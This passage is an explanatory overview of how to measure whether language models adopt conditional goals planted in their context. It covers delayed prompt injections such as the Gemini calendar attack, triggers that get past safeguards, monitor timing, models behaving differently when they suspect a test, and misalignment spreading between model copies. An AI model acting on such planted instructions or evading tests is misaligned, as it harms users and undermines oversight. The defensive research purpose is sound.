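# Measuring whether language models adopt conditional goals from their context

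## What it means for a model to take on a conditional goal from its context

Large language models act on text they receive from people and other software. This text can include a *conditional instruction*, which asks for an action once a stated condition holds. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise the morning's email, and a stranger has written in one of the messages that the assistant should forward the user's mail to an outside address when the user next says "thanks". The assistant writes the summary and forwards nothing. A few exchanges later, the user types "thanks". Some models will then forward the mail and others will not, though their conversations may have looked the same until that point.

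*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same case as its running example, and a similar attack has worked on a commercial product. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) sent calendar invitations to their own accounts on Google's Gemini assistants, with a conditional instruction in each title. When the user asked about upcoming events, the assistant read the title along with the rest of the calendar. When the user then thanked it, it switched on a boiler or opened the windows. Delaying the action until the user's thanks also got the attack past a safeguard. Only a central model could start other components, so the calendar component could not reach the home controls itself, but it passed its output, including the instruction, to the central model, which could. The researchers told Google in February 2025, and Google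 added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links, and classifiers for injected instructions.

In both cases the "thanks" is the *trigger*, the later event that meets the condition. *Dormancy* is the period before the trigger, when the model has read the instruction but does not act on it. Both cases also involve a *planted instruction*, one that an attacker or experimenter, rather than the user, puts into the text. A user can also give a conditional instruction, such as "when Ana's report arrives, send it to the board", which a good assistant should carry out.

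### Where the instruction sits

A model produces text one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its *context window* is all the text it can draw on for the next token, including the reply so far. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a page of developer documentation, gives a limit of a million tokens for most of the company's current models. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* equates that to about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. A conversation consists of *turns*, each with a user's message and the model's response. At every turn the software sends the model the whole conversation again, so the full text of the stranger's email is still in the context window at turn six.

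The window also holds other text. A company that builds a product on a model usually adds a *system prompt*, standing instructions that the user may never see. An *agent* is a model set up to act as well as converse. It issues *tool calls*, structured requests that make the surrounding software search a mailbox, send a message or run a program. The results come back as more text, which is how the email got in. When the window is nearly full, the software can replace the history with a summary, a step called *compaction*, and the summary may leave out the instruction. Some products also save notes for later conversations. Whatever an agent keeps from one request to the next, including history, stored memory and reusable skill files, is called *persistent state*.

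An *indirect prompt injection* is an instruction hidden in material that an agent reads and the user did not write. An *imperative injection* tells the agent to act immediately, while the email in the example makes the action depend on a condition. Both exploit the same weakness. Current models "simply do not enforce a security boundary" between instructions and data, writes David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025). A database handles a command and a customer's name as different kinds of thing, whereas a language model receives both in a single sequence of tokens and predicts the next one.

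Developers try to train models to make this distinction. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) ranks system messages as most trusted, followed by developers, users and tool results, and OpenAI wants its models to ignore malicious instructions in tool results. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says Claude should treat instructions in a shared email as information about the email and should not obey them. By either standard, the assistant should do nothing when the user says "thanks", except perhaps mention the odd message. This training changes how often a model obeys a stranger's instructions, but that rate still has to be measured.

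### What carries over from the reading to the trigger

Reading the email does not change the model's *weights*, the numbers fixed by training. In the notation of *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), the model draws its next token *y* from a distribution *p*(*y* | *P*, *x*; *θ*), where *P* is the material in the prompt, *x* the current input and *θ* the weights. A conversation changes *P* and *x* but not *θ*.

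*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) describes most of today's AI systems as static after deployment, but presents a method that keeps training a model on the text it is processing. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) surveys several more such methods. In a model trained this way, an instruction could pass from the context into the weights. It would then start to resemble a *trained-in trigger*, a conditional behaviour that training has stored in the weights.

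In an ordinary model the only route from the email to the forwarded mail runs through *attention*, the operation by which one token's computation draws on others. Laus, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026), in *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding*, give a compact account of it. The model is a stack of layers, and in each layer it computes three vectors for every token: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. For the token at position *t*, it compares the query with the key of every token up to that point, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. Leaving out a final fixed transformation, and writing *d* for the length of the key vectors:

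$$a_{ti}=\frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j\le t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})},\qquad o_t=\sum_{i\le t}a_{ti}\,v_i$$

Past keys and values never change, so the software stores them in a *key-value cache* and computes new ones only for new tokens.

Because *i* ≤ *t*, a token can draw only on itself and on earlier tokens, so the keys and values at the email's position are final before the user types the trigger, "thanks". If "thanks" leads to a forwarded message, some query at or after it must have put weight on an earlier position that carried the instruction's influence. That position may be in the email itself or in later text whose computation had already drawn on the email. The model could have stored either of two quite different things there, and which one is an open question.

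### Preparing early or connecting late

The model may *prepare early*. While processing the email, it computes the meaning of the sentence and also something like a pending action with a condition attached, which the trigger later sets off. Or it may *connect late*. It stores what it would store for any sentence of that kind, and only at the trigger recognizes that "thanks" meets the condition and decides whether to act on a stranger's request. Mixtures are possible. A model that reasons in writing before it replies could also write itself a note. Whether the note stays in the context depends on the product, since Anthropic keeps earlier reasoning for its newer models and strips it for many older ones.

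A transformer can learn to prepare for an event that will probably not happen. Training encourages preparation because an error at a later token also corrects the computation at the earlier tokens it drew on. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) calls deliberate preparation *pre-caching*, and distinguishes it from *breadcrumbs*, where whatever helps with the present token happens to help later as well. The paper compares ordinary models with "myopic" ones, which are trained without those backward corrections. In an artificial number task, a value computed at one position might be needed at any of the next ten. The ordinary model stored the value even at a setting where, about nine times in ten, no later position would use it. Its error at that setting was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model and 1.26 for always answering zero.

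The result was weaker on ordinary language. Wu and colleagues found little pre-caching in the small model GPT-2 and more in a model of 2.8 billion parameters. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) reports that in Gemma 2, pre-cached features contributed less to predicting upcoming tokens than features serving the present token did, which favours the breadcrumbs explanation. How far ahead a model plans also seems to depend on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), models trained on artificial grammars encoded only a few tokens ahead, while models trained to find paths encoded much more of the route. All these results come from small models and mostly concern short distances.

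Two other experiments are closer to the email example. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-70B short stories about two characters filling containers with drinks, then asked what one of them believed. By swapping internal activations between runs, they found that the model had stored the drink at its place in the story, together with a kind of address. The model formed a pointer matching that address and retrieved the drink only after the question arrived. At the final token, layers 34 to 52 held the pointer, and the drink appeared only after layer 56. Prakash and colleagues suggest that the connection comes late because the model can't tell what the question will be while it is reading the story. A conditional instruction, by contrast, names its trigger in advance, so the model has something specific to prepare for.

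Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026), in *Test, then Route*, studied explicit rules of the form "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat". In the smallest of their three models, the outcome of the test first appeared at the number itself, around layer 14, then moved to the end of the prompt, and became an answer word only at layer 23. The model could hardly have run the test earlier in the prompt, because it had not yet seen the number. The "then" half may be ready earlier. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) finds that models take in the consequent of a conditional sentence within the first five or so layers, but any model must do this to understand the sentence, whether or not it later acts on it. On balance, late connection with some groundwork during reading is the better guess for the email, but it is only a guess, because none of these studies includes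 a wait of several turns or a tool call at the end.

Whether the model uses early preparation or late connection affects how soon a monitor could tell that it will act on the instruction. With early preparation, a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations, might detect the pending action during dormancy, while there is still time to remove the email. With late connection, a probe could detect during dormancy only that the context contains a conditional instruction, which a scan of the email might have revealed anyway. The model would not yet have computed whether to follow the instruction, so the monitor would have to work between the "thanks" and the tool call. Telling the two apart requires experiments on the activations, because both can produce the same behaviour.

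### Adoption as a matter of behaviour

Since the mechanism is unsettled, it is better to define *adoption* without one: a change in what the model would do at the trigger, caused by the instruction having been in its context. The natural comparison is with a *clean twin*, a run identical in every way except that the planted instruction is missing. Models choose their tokens partly at random, so the comparison is between rates:

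$$\text{adoption}=P(\text{action}\mid\text{instruction, trigger})-P(\text{action}\mid\text{no instruction, trigger})$$

If an agent forwarded the mail in 30 of 100 runs with the email and in 1 of 100 matched runs without the instruction, the instruction would account for 29 percentage points. Security researchers often report only the first rate, which they call the *attack success rate*. For the goal to be conditional, the agent must also forward the mail more often when the trigger occurs than when it doesn't. An agent that forwards the mail whatever the user types next is following a delayed order, and some of the invitations that Nassi and colleagues sent set a condition so loose that almost any reply would have met it.

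Because the definition uses the word "would", an agent whose user never says "thanks" may still have adopted the instruction. An experimenter can find out by copying the conversation at any point and adding the trigger to the copy, but a defender who does not know the trigger cannot do this.

A model that has opened the email has the instruction in its context and may be able to recite it, but neither amounts to adopting the goal. *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses conversations in which a user mentions, say, having put a cello in the boot of a taxi, and much later announces that they have arrived. When asked directly where the cello was, leading models answered about 98% of such questions correctly in conversations of up to 100,000 tokens. When the model had to bring up the cello unprompted, performance fell clearly as the conversation grew. This test is harder than the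 email case because the users never gave an instruction, but it shows that models can recall a fact when asked and still fail to act on it unprompted.

Whether a model approves of a conditional goal is separate from whether it acts on it. A model might call the stranger's request malicious when asked and still forward the mail when it sees "thanks", or call the request reasonable and never act on it. Asking also adds text to the context, which may change what the model does next. "Goal" is used in a weak sense here. A high rate of acting on one trigger does not show that the model would pursue the same end by other means if its first attempt failed.

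These rates matter for reliability, security and alignment. An assistant that loses track of deferred requests is unreliable at ordinary work. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4.1's overall score dropped from 60% to 45% when the conversations grew to 40,000 tokens. Adding a condition can also make an attack more effective. When Szczepaniak and colleagues gave models the same malicious goals in conditional and imperative forms, the models carried out an average of 16.5% of the conditional versions and 2.4% of the imperative ones. Alignment researchers worry that tests before release can't detect a goal that a model picks up afterwards from something it reads at work. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that dangerous motives could arise in this way and pass between copies of a model through shared text. It argues that this is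 the most likely route in the near future to an AI that works consistently against its developers, though still quite an unlikely one with current systems, which are poor at long-term planning and at staying unnoticed.

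## How to design a test for delayed conditional behaviour

In a single trial for measuring any of these rates, the experimenter plants an instruction, runs some unrelated turns, presents the trigger and records what the agent does. Published tests follow this sequence but compare the result with different things, and most of the effort in designing a good test goes into those comparisons.

### One trial, step by step

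For the email example, the experimenter sets up a practice mailbox with working tools for searching, reading and sending, and puts the conditional instruction in one of the messages. A simulated user asks for a summary of the morning's mail. When the agent calls its reading tool, the instruction enters the context with the rest of the mail.

The log should confirm that the agent received the planted content. In *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, Leong (2026) describes a first screen of 21 models that produced no leaks in 210 runs because the document store the agents searched was empty. Once the store held the malicious document, three Gemini models that had looked resistant leaked data in 1, 5 and 10 out of 10 runs. The log should also show that the agent has not yet acted on the planted content. In *Plant, Persist, Trigger*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) count an attack as delayed only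 if the attacker's aim is unmet during the request that plants the content and met during a later one.

The unrelated turns come next, such as a question about train times and a request to rewrite a paragraph. They must not meet the condition by accident, which is a risk with a word as common as "thanks". They also should not bring the instruction back into the model's context. In 1,480 of 2,520 attack runs, Leong's agents searched the document store again during an unrelated session and so encountered the malicious document a second time. For the models that did this, Leong could not attribute the later leaks to stored memory alone.

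The experimenter then saves the whole state, including the mailbox and any notes, and makes two copies. The user sends the trigger in one copy and a neutral message in the other. The copies are identical up to that point, so the earlier conversation cannot explain a difference between them. *ATBench* (2026), a benchmark of agent records for safety evaluation, similarly has safe and unsafe versions of its delayed cases that share their earlier context and diverge at the trigger. After the trigger or neutral message, the software logs every tool call, with its arguments and turn number, for a fixed number of turns.

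### Four cells and one number

Telling a conditional goal from a delayed order, or from something the agent does after "thanks" anyway, takes four groups of runs, or cells: with and without the instruction, and with and without the trigger. Write *P*₁₁ for the action rate with both, *P*₁₀ with the instruction only, *P*₀₁ with the trigger only and *P*₀₀ with neither. The adoption effect is

$$D=(P_{11}-P_{10})-(P_{01}-P_{00})$$

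The first bracket is how much the trigger raises the action rate when the instruction is in the context, and the second is how much the trigger raises it without the instruction. *D* is stricter than *P*₁₁ − *P*₀₁, the simple comparison with a clean twin at the trigger, because it also subtracts the instruction's effect on the action rate when the trigger never appears.

Here is an invented example with 200 scenarios, each run once in every cell:

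| | User says "thanks" | User sends a neutral message |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction planted | 62 of 200 (31%) | 4 of 200 (2%) |
| Clean twin | 2 of 200 (1%) | 1 of 200 (0.5%) |

The trigger adds 29 points with the instruction and half a point without it, so *D* is 28.5 points. A bare attack success rate would be 31%, which looks close enough. But two quite different agents could have produced the same 31%, as these further invented figures show:

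| Agent | *P*₁₁ | *P*₁₀ | *P*₀₁ | *P*₀₀ | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (the example above) | 31% | 2% | 1% | 0.5% | 28.5 |
| B | 31% | 30% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5 |
| C | 31% | 2% | 28% | 0.5% | 1.5 |

Agent B obeys the stranger but ignores the condition, and forwards the mail at the next opportunity. Agent C forwards mail when a conversation ends, perhaps because its system prompt asks it to archive finished work, and the planted email has little influence on this. Only agent A has adopted a conditional goal from its context. Agent B needs protection against injected instructions in general, and agent C needs a better system prompt.

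*D* should still appear alongside the four rates. If an agent does something in 90% of runs after the trigger even without the instruction, the instruction can raise that rate by at most ten percentage points, so a small *D* would be weak evidence of whether the agent had adopted it.

In the email example, both mailboxes should contain the outside address somewhere innocent, such as the contact list, and the clean twin should have a harmless sentence of similar length in place of the instruction. Leong's runs without an attack gave the agent only the final task, with no earlier sessions and no malicious document. None of the 2,520 runs set off the leak detector, but the agent could hardly have written to the attacker's address, because it appeared nowhere in them. Leong therefore treats these runs as a check for false alarms on ordinary work.

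Reporting all four cells is a proposal for tests of this kind, but the arithmetic is standard for a two-factor experiment. Some parts of the design are already in use. For instance, Zhang and colleagues kept a scenario only if the trigger alone did not produce the expected reminder. They also required a leading model to succeed when the fact and the trigger were adjacent, which shows that the scenario makes sense without a delay.

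### Further controls

The four cells don't rule out other mistakes, which need further controls. Some are already in use. Researchers compare conditional instructions with imperative ones and check whether a task is possible at all, and *TriggerBench* includes a form of cancellation. Controls that use near-miss triggers or quoted text are still only proposals for instructions planted in the context.

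A conditional instruction should be compared with the same request written as a plain order, because an agent that obeys almost anything it reads will obey both. Without this comparison, an experimenter might attribute a success to the condition when a plain order would have worked too. Both versions need the same number of turns, as in Szczepaniak and colleagues' "explosive prompt" experiment, so that the conditional version doesn't get an extra chance to work.

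One control is to have the user ask for the act directly, because a rate of zero may only mean that the agent can't operate the forwarding tool. Li and colleagues dropped candidate tasks that failed even when the user gave the attack instruction directly. In their results, the small model Qwen3-4B carried out 27.2% of planted instructions that stayed in the conversation history, 0.6% of those kept in skill files and none of those kept in memory. They suspect that the model was bad at using memory and skills. If an agent refuses the direct request, it may still be able to do the act, because a capable agent may decline a harmful request from anyone. A harmless request that needs the same tool calls is a better test of ability.

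The trigger turn has to give the agent a natural opportunity to take the action being tested. Leong found three models that never leaked data when the user asked for a draft email but did when the user asked them to send one. A simple check is to count how often the agent uses the sending tool for any purpose in the trigger turn. The neutral message should offer the same opportunity. When Leong replaced a request for a status email with one for an internal memo, one model went from leaking in all 40 runs to leaking in none. The memo removed the need to write to anyone outside, so the change could be due to the lack of opportunity as much as to the missing trigger. The model's behaviour also did not reproduce in a later setup.

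The test should include near-miss triggers, which resemble the stated condition but don't meet it. Suppose the instruction tells an agent to forward the mail when the user says "thanks". An agent that does so might be responding to that word or to any friendly sign-off. Some near misses should use a form of the word for another purpose, as in "write a thank-you note to Ana", and others should express the same sentiment in different words, as in "much appreciated". If the agent also forwards the mail after these, it is responding to a broader condition than the stated one. A defender who had tested only the exact word would then underestimate how often the attack would be triggered.

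A test needs cases in which the instruction is cancelled before the trigger, because acting at the trigger does not show that the agent keeps track of whether the instruction still applies. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting gave the right reminder in 98% of standard cases. When an intermediate turn had removed the need for a reminder, for example because the user had already restored a security setting, the model correctly stayed silent in only 44% of cases. The standard cases alone would have suggested that the model remembered pending matters almost perfectly, but much of its score came from a habit of reminding. Because a cancellation also mentions the action again, the test also needs a control turn that mentions the action without cancelling it.

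**The same text as material to discuss.** A user might paste the stranger's email into the conversation and ask for a translation, or ask what makes it look like phishing. If the agent later forwards mail as often as it did when the email wasn't quoted, the words alone are enough to produce the action, and the result doesn't show that the agent accepted a request from the sender. Quoted text is also useful for testing probes, alongside their own clean twins, because a probe may have learned only to recognise the wording of an instruction.

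At the trigger, the experimenter can also easily make another copy of the conversation and ask the model directly what the email said, as Zhang and colleagues did about the cello. A correct answer rules out forgetting as the reason for a failure to act.

### What to vary

Experimenters can measure delay in turns or in tokens, but published tests often change both together. Ten short exchanges about train times may add a thousand tokens, while one long report may add forty thousand. An experimenter who only adds turns will not know whether any decline in the behaviour comes from the number of intervening requests or from the amount of text. Testing every combination of few or many turns with little or much text separates the two effects.

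The experimenter can also vary the source of the instruction by putting the same sentence in the system prompt, a user message, a tool result or a note the model saved earlier. A high *D* is desirable if the request is the user's own, but a security failure if it comes from a stranger's email. A note the experimenter wrote in the model's style may not have the same effect as one the model chose to write. If the model saves its own notes, the experimenter should score whether it stores the instruction separately from whether it acts on it, as Leong does.

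A trigger can be a word, an event such as the arrival of a report, a time, or a fact that the agent has to infer, such as that the user manages the company's accounts. The choice of trigger can greatly change the result. Li and colleagues first used a trigger tied to the tool that the later request called for, and Qwen3.5-Plus carried out the planted action in 12% of cases. The rate was 88% when the trigger was a reference to a time in the user's message, such as a deadline, and 72% when it was a place name or keyword. They compared these rates with the rate for the tool-based trigger, not with runs without the planted instruction, so the comparison doesn't show how often the added wording alone would have led to the action. The rest of the message containing the trigger also matters. When Zhang and colleagues added an unrelated request to that message but kept the trigger's wording the same,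 GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 63% to 22%.

Finally, the action can be harmless or harmful. If a model labels a message "reviewed" in 80% of runs when the trigger appears, but forwards private mail in 5%, it evidently detects the trigger and refrains from the harmful action. With only the harmful action, the test would have suggested that the model had lost track of the instruction. Harmless actions are also safer to study, and Leong used simulated project documents in place of real secrets. Leong cautions that the rates may depend on the instructed action, so a rate measured with a harmless action doesn't necessarily apply to a harmful one.

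### When the model suspects a test

A practice mailbox contains many signs that no real person is using it, and current models are fairly good at noticing them. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which kind each one was. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks test transcripts above real ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. The newest model did best within each of the three commercial model families in the study.

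A model that suspects a test might refuse the planted instruction because it expects to be checked, which would make it look safer than it is. It might also follow the instruction because it believes no real mail will be sent, in which case the test overstates the danger. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that recognising a test when asked and behaving differently because of it can diverge substantially. A high recognition score is therefore a reason for caution about a result, but it does not show whether the result is wrong or in which direction.

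The four-cell design does not remove the effect of a model suspecting a test. An odd instruction in an email is a strong hint of a test, and it appears in two of the cells but not in their matched counterparts, so subtraction leaves its influence in *D*. Hints shared by all four cells can also distort *D*, because the rates in the other three cells are already near zero and general suspicion therefore mostly lowers *P*₁₁. Small flaws in the setting may add to this suspicion. In Leong's main experiment, all 2,720 calendar look-ups came back empty, which would be strange in a real office.

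Some researchers search the transcripts for signs of suspicion that the run is a test. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) describes a keyword search through replies and reasoning summaries from 1,680 runs. Most hits concerned the task itself, such as an "evaluator" named in a ledger report. The clear cases of suspicion usually came with a refusal or a safe completion, though in one the model still carried out the behaviour under study. This kind of search misses any suspicion the model doesn't write down, and nobody knows how common that is.

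A better approach, though still a proposal, is to vary how realistic the setting is and see whether *D* changes. The experimenter can run the same scenarios in a bare mailbox and in one with years of ordinary clutter, then ask a copy of the model in each cell whether it thinks the conversation was a test. The question goes to a copy because asking it in the original conversation would reveal the test. If *D* stays the same while the models' suspicion falls, suspicion is probably not driving the result. Scripted replies keep the unrelated turns identical across cells, but they may also affect suspicion. *EvalDetectBench* shows that which model wrote a transcript accounts for about 11% of the variance in how test-like the transcript appears to other models.

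### Scoring what the agent did

If the action is a tool call, a program can score it. In the email example, the rule might require a call to the sending tool after the trigger, with the outside address as recipient and the private message in the body. This is established practice. Szczepaniak and colleagues count a success only when the call runs against a working test environment. Li and colleagues first considered using commercial language models to judge whole runs but found them too unreliable, so they wrote a rule for each case that checks the order of the calls and their critical arguments.

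Rules can also be wrong. Li and colleagues had two people independently check 100 cases from the planted-attack benchmark. They agreed on 97 of the rules and on 97 of the decisions about whether an attack had succeeded. But one checker marked 10 of the rules as faulty and the other marked 11, so part of their agreement was that certain rules were faulty. A benchmark with one doubtful rule in ten can still show a gap of 30 points, but it is a poor basis for ranking two models that differ by three points.

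An agent's statements are weak evidence of its actions. In a separate experiment on coding agents, Leong found that models often described an injected instruction as suspicious and carried it out in the same run, so a judge that read only their prose might have passed them. Some outcomes, however, exist only as prose. The right response to the cello in the taxi, for example, is a sentence that can be worded in many ways. Zhang and colleagues therefore use GPT-4o as a judge, guided by worked examples, and compare its verdicts with those of human experts. This is reasonable as long as the human check covers hard cases, such as a reply that mentions the cello without telling the user to fetch it.

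### How sure the numbers are

Suppose an agent forwards nothing in 30 runs. The textbook margin of error for a rate *p̂* over *n* runs is 1.96 times the square root of *p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*, which comes to zero here, as if the experimenter could be certain. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that this method also gives intervals that are too narrow in less extreme cases. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which is

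$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z\approx1.96$$

If the agent never acts, the upper end of the interval simplifies to *z*²/(*n* + *z*²). For 0 of 30 runs it is about 11%, so the result is compatible with an agent that forwards the mail one time in nine. For 0 of 10 it is 28%, and getting it below 1% takes about 380 runs with no action. In the invented example, the interval for 62 of 200 is 25% to 38%.

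Each scenario runs in every cell, so the right comparison is within scenarios. McNemar's test does this for two cells at a time. Let *b* be the number of scenarios in which the agent acted only with the instruction, and *c* the number in which it acted only without it. Scenarios with the same outcome in both cells drop out because, as *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) puts it, they "carry no information about a difference". If the instruction made no difference, each of the remaining scenarios would be as likely to fall in *b* as in *c*, like a coin toss. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) gives the exact probability:

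$$p=\min\{1,\;2\Pr[\mathrm{Binom}(b+c,\tfrac12)\le\min(b,c)]\}$$

In the example, the agent acted after the trigger in 62 scenarios with the instruction and in 2 without it. If it acted both with and without the instruction in one of those scenarios, *b* is 61 and *c* is 1, and chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. If *b* were 5 and *c* were 1, *p* would be 0.22, which is weak evidence that the instruction had an effect. The library *evalci* (2026) uses the exact version of the test when *b* + *c* is below 25 and an approximation above that.

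Neither McNemar's test nor Wilson intervals apply directly to *D*, which involves four cells. One proposal is to compute *D* separately for each scenario, counting an action as 1 and no action as 0, and then treat the 200 values as a single sample. This extends the advice in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which recommends analysing differences question by question when comparing two models. If the outcomes in the four cells of the example were unrelated, the standard error would be about 3.5 points and the 95% interval for *D* would run from about 22 to 35 points. Miller relies on the normal approximation that Bowyer and colleagues criticise. The disagreement hardly matters with 200 scenarios and an effect this large, but it would matter with 30 scenarios. A permutation test is a useful check. It randomly flips the signs of the per-scenario values many times and counts how often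 the average is at least as large as the one observed.

All these methods assume that the scenarios are independent. If the agent responds the same way to every version of a template, two hundred scenarios made from ten templates are closer to ten observations than to two hundred. Miller gives a correction for such clusters, which tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension benchmark. Repeating each scenario reduces the noise from the model's random choice of tokens, but only up to a limit. In one of Miller's worked cases, four runs per question halve the variance, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. Setting the model to its least random mode is a poor substitute for repeats because it changes the behaviour under study.

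How much a null result means depends on the number of runs. Leong calculates that a test with 40 runs per cell has only a 21% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 0% and 10%. With 200 runs per cell, the same kind of test would almost always detect it. Models that run on a company's servers may also change from day to day. GPT-5.5 leaked in none of Leong's 10 runs on one day and in 8 of 30 on the next, though this could be chance. Running the four cells in random order on the same day keeps such changes from affecting *D*.

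A study with six controls and several delays produces dozens of comparisons, and some will look significant by chance. Leong recorded 115 planned comparisons before collecting the data and applied Holm's correction, which sets a stricter threshold the more comparisons there are. Leong later left out seven comparisons after seeing that one model had no attacks to prevent, and reported that keeping them would have raised the number of significant results from 10 to 12. Readers can judge that decision because the plan was on record.

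### Plotting action against delay

The test should use several delays to show how the model's behaviour changes with distance. Li and colleagues placed the trigger at six distances, up to 20 requests, and found that one model's rate fell from 62.7% to 40.7% when the planted content stayed in the conversation. They tested false facts, such as a wrong saved account number, but the method carries over to conditional instructions. The experimenter runs the same scenarios at every delay, using a fresh copy each time, because an earlier trigger in the same conversation may affect how the model responds to a later one.

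The plot should show all four cells, each with its Wilson interval. More turns give the agent more chances to forward mail for unrelated reasons, so the forwarding rate in the clean twins may rise and *D* may fall even if *P*₁₁ stays the same. *P*₁₁ can also fall for several reasons. For example, the model may no longer connect the trigger with the instruction, or it may have become worse at using its tools in a long conversation. Plotting the direct request and the recall question at the same delays helps distinguish these causes. If the context is compacted partway through, the curve should mark where, since compaction may have removed the instruction.

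## Whether models carry out deferred instructions that users want

An agent that does nothing when the trigger arrives may have rejected the planted instruction, or it may be bad at carrying out deferred requests of any kind. Distinguishing these explanations requires a baseline for how often models carry out users' deferred requests when no attacker is present. The evidence so far suggests that models usually still have access to the request but often fail to act on it at the right moment.

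### Prospective memory

Psychologists call this ability *prospective memory*, remembering to carry out an intention at a later time or event while busy with something else. Since a 1990 paper by Gilles Einstein and Mark McDaniel, they have distinguished *event-based* cues, such as passing a bakery, from *time-based* cues, such as nine o'clock. With a time-based cue, the person has to remember to check the clock because nothing in the surroundings prompts them.

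In *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents*, Bei, Liu and colleagues (2026) borrow a four-stage account from psychology, in which a person forms an intention, keeps it during other activities, notices when to start and then acts. An assistant told "when Ana's report arrives, send it to the board" can fail at any of these stages, by misunderstanding the request, forgetting it during a morning of other work, not recognising the report when it comes in or not sending it.

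People also make the opposite mistake, a *commission error*, in which they carry out an intention that is already finished or cancelled. *The Effect of Implementation Intentions on Prospective Memory Commission Errors* gives the example of buying bread twice. *Dissociating sub-processes of aftereffects of completed intentions* describes a laboratory procedure for producing such errors. Participants press a key whenever a certain symbol appears during another task. The experimenter then tells them that the key-pressing is over and shows the symbol again. In one experiment reviewed in *Mechanisms of Forgetting*, the rate of commission errors was 40% with no extra mental load and 74% under a moderate load. *The role of cue salience in prospective memory commission errors* (Mello, Matos and Albuquerque, 2024) examines intentions cancelled before anyone has acted on them, which is closer to the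 case of a user who changes their mind.

Psychologists explain these errors by how people divide their attention. Nobody has shown that these explanations apply to transformers, but the tests are easy to adapt for language models.

### A simulated week of errands

*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) adapts Virtual Week, a board-game-style test for people. The agent goes through seven simulated days in 80 steps. At each step it reads a short scene, picks an everyday activity such as pouring coffee, and can also choose actions from a menu that mixes real tasks with decoys. Of the 81 scored tasks, some depend on an event in the scene, some on the time, and some on news that the agent sees only if it checks a channel such as email. Eleven updates cancel, change or reschedule earlier tasks.

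The score penalises both missed and unwanted actions. If *TP* is the number of due actions the agent chose, *FP* the number it chose wrongly and *FN* the number it missed, then

$$\text{Set-F1}=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

Eight models averaged 60.0% without any aids. In the best setup, which let the model switch on a periodic nudge to check for news, they averaged 65.1%, and GPT-5.4 reached 79.1%. In that setup the agents completed 54.7% of the tasks that required checking the clock, but only 10.0% of those that required checking another channel. They completed half of the tasks announced on an earlier day. Forcing a nudge every 30 simulated minutes raised the completion rate for clock tasks to 60.4%, while wrong actions across all models rose from 178 to 489.

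These results come from one simulated week with seven tasks that run across days, so the figure for those tasks is rough. The poor results on hidden channels also matter less for the email example, because the user's "thanks" appears in the context whether or not the agent looks for it.

Bei and colleagues tried to improve on this with PRO-MEMORY, an agent framework that keeps a separate list of pending intentions. Each entry holds a goal, a condition if the user gave one, a one-off or recurring label, and links to the messages that support it. At each step, the language model compares the relevant entries with the latest observation and decides whether to act, look for more information or wait. The framework deletes a one-off entry once the agent has issued the action, and any entry the user withdraws.

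On *PM-Bench*, PRO-MEMORY raised GPT-4o's score from 0.48 to 0.70 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 0.52 to 0.76. Sonnet also received feedback from the scorer after each simulated day, so part of its gain may come from that. In one case, the user planned a call to an insurance desk and later cancelled it, and PRO-MEMORY did not propose it at the scheduled time. A-Mem, a system that retrieves related notes, retrieved a relevant note but proposed the call too early, then proposed it again after the cancellation.

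Tests that removed parts of the framework support the same conclusion. With Claude Haiku 4.5, wiping the list at every new event lowered the score by only 1.9 points, possibly because the model could still draw on its own context. Replacing the linked messages with the most recent ones lowered it by 8.5 points and more than doubled the false alarms. For that model, judging whether an intention was due seems to have been harder than retaining it. *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped* (2026) describes a system that also stores pending intentions separately. With this system, small models beat the best published *PM-Bench* result for large ones. A list of this kind could also hold a stranger's request if the software wrongly treated it as the user's, but neither benchmark used by Bei and colleagues includes an attacker.

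### Recalling a fact and acting on it

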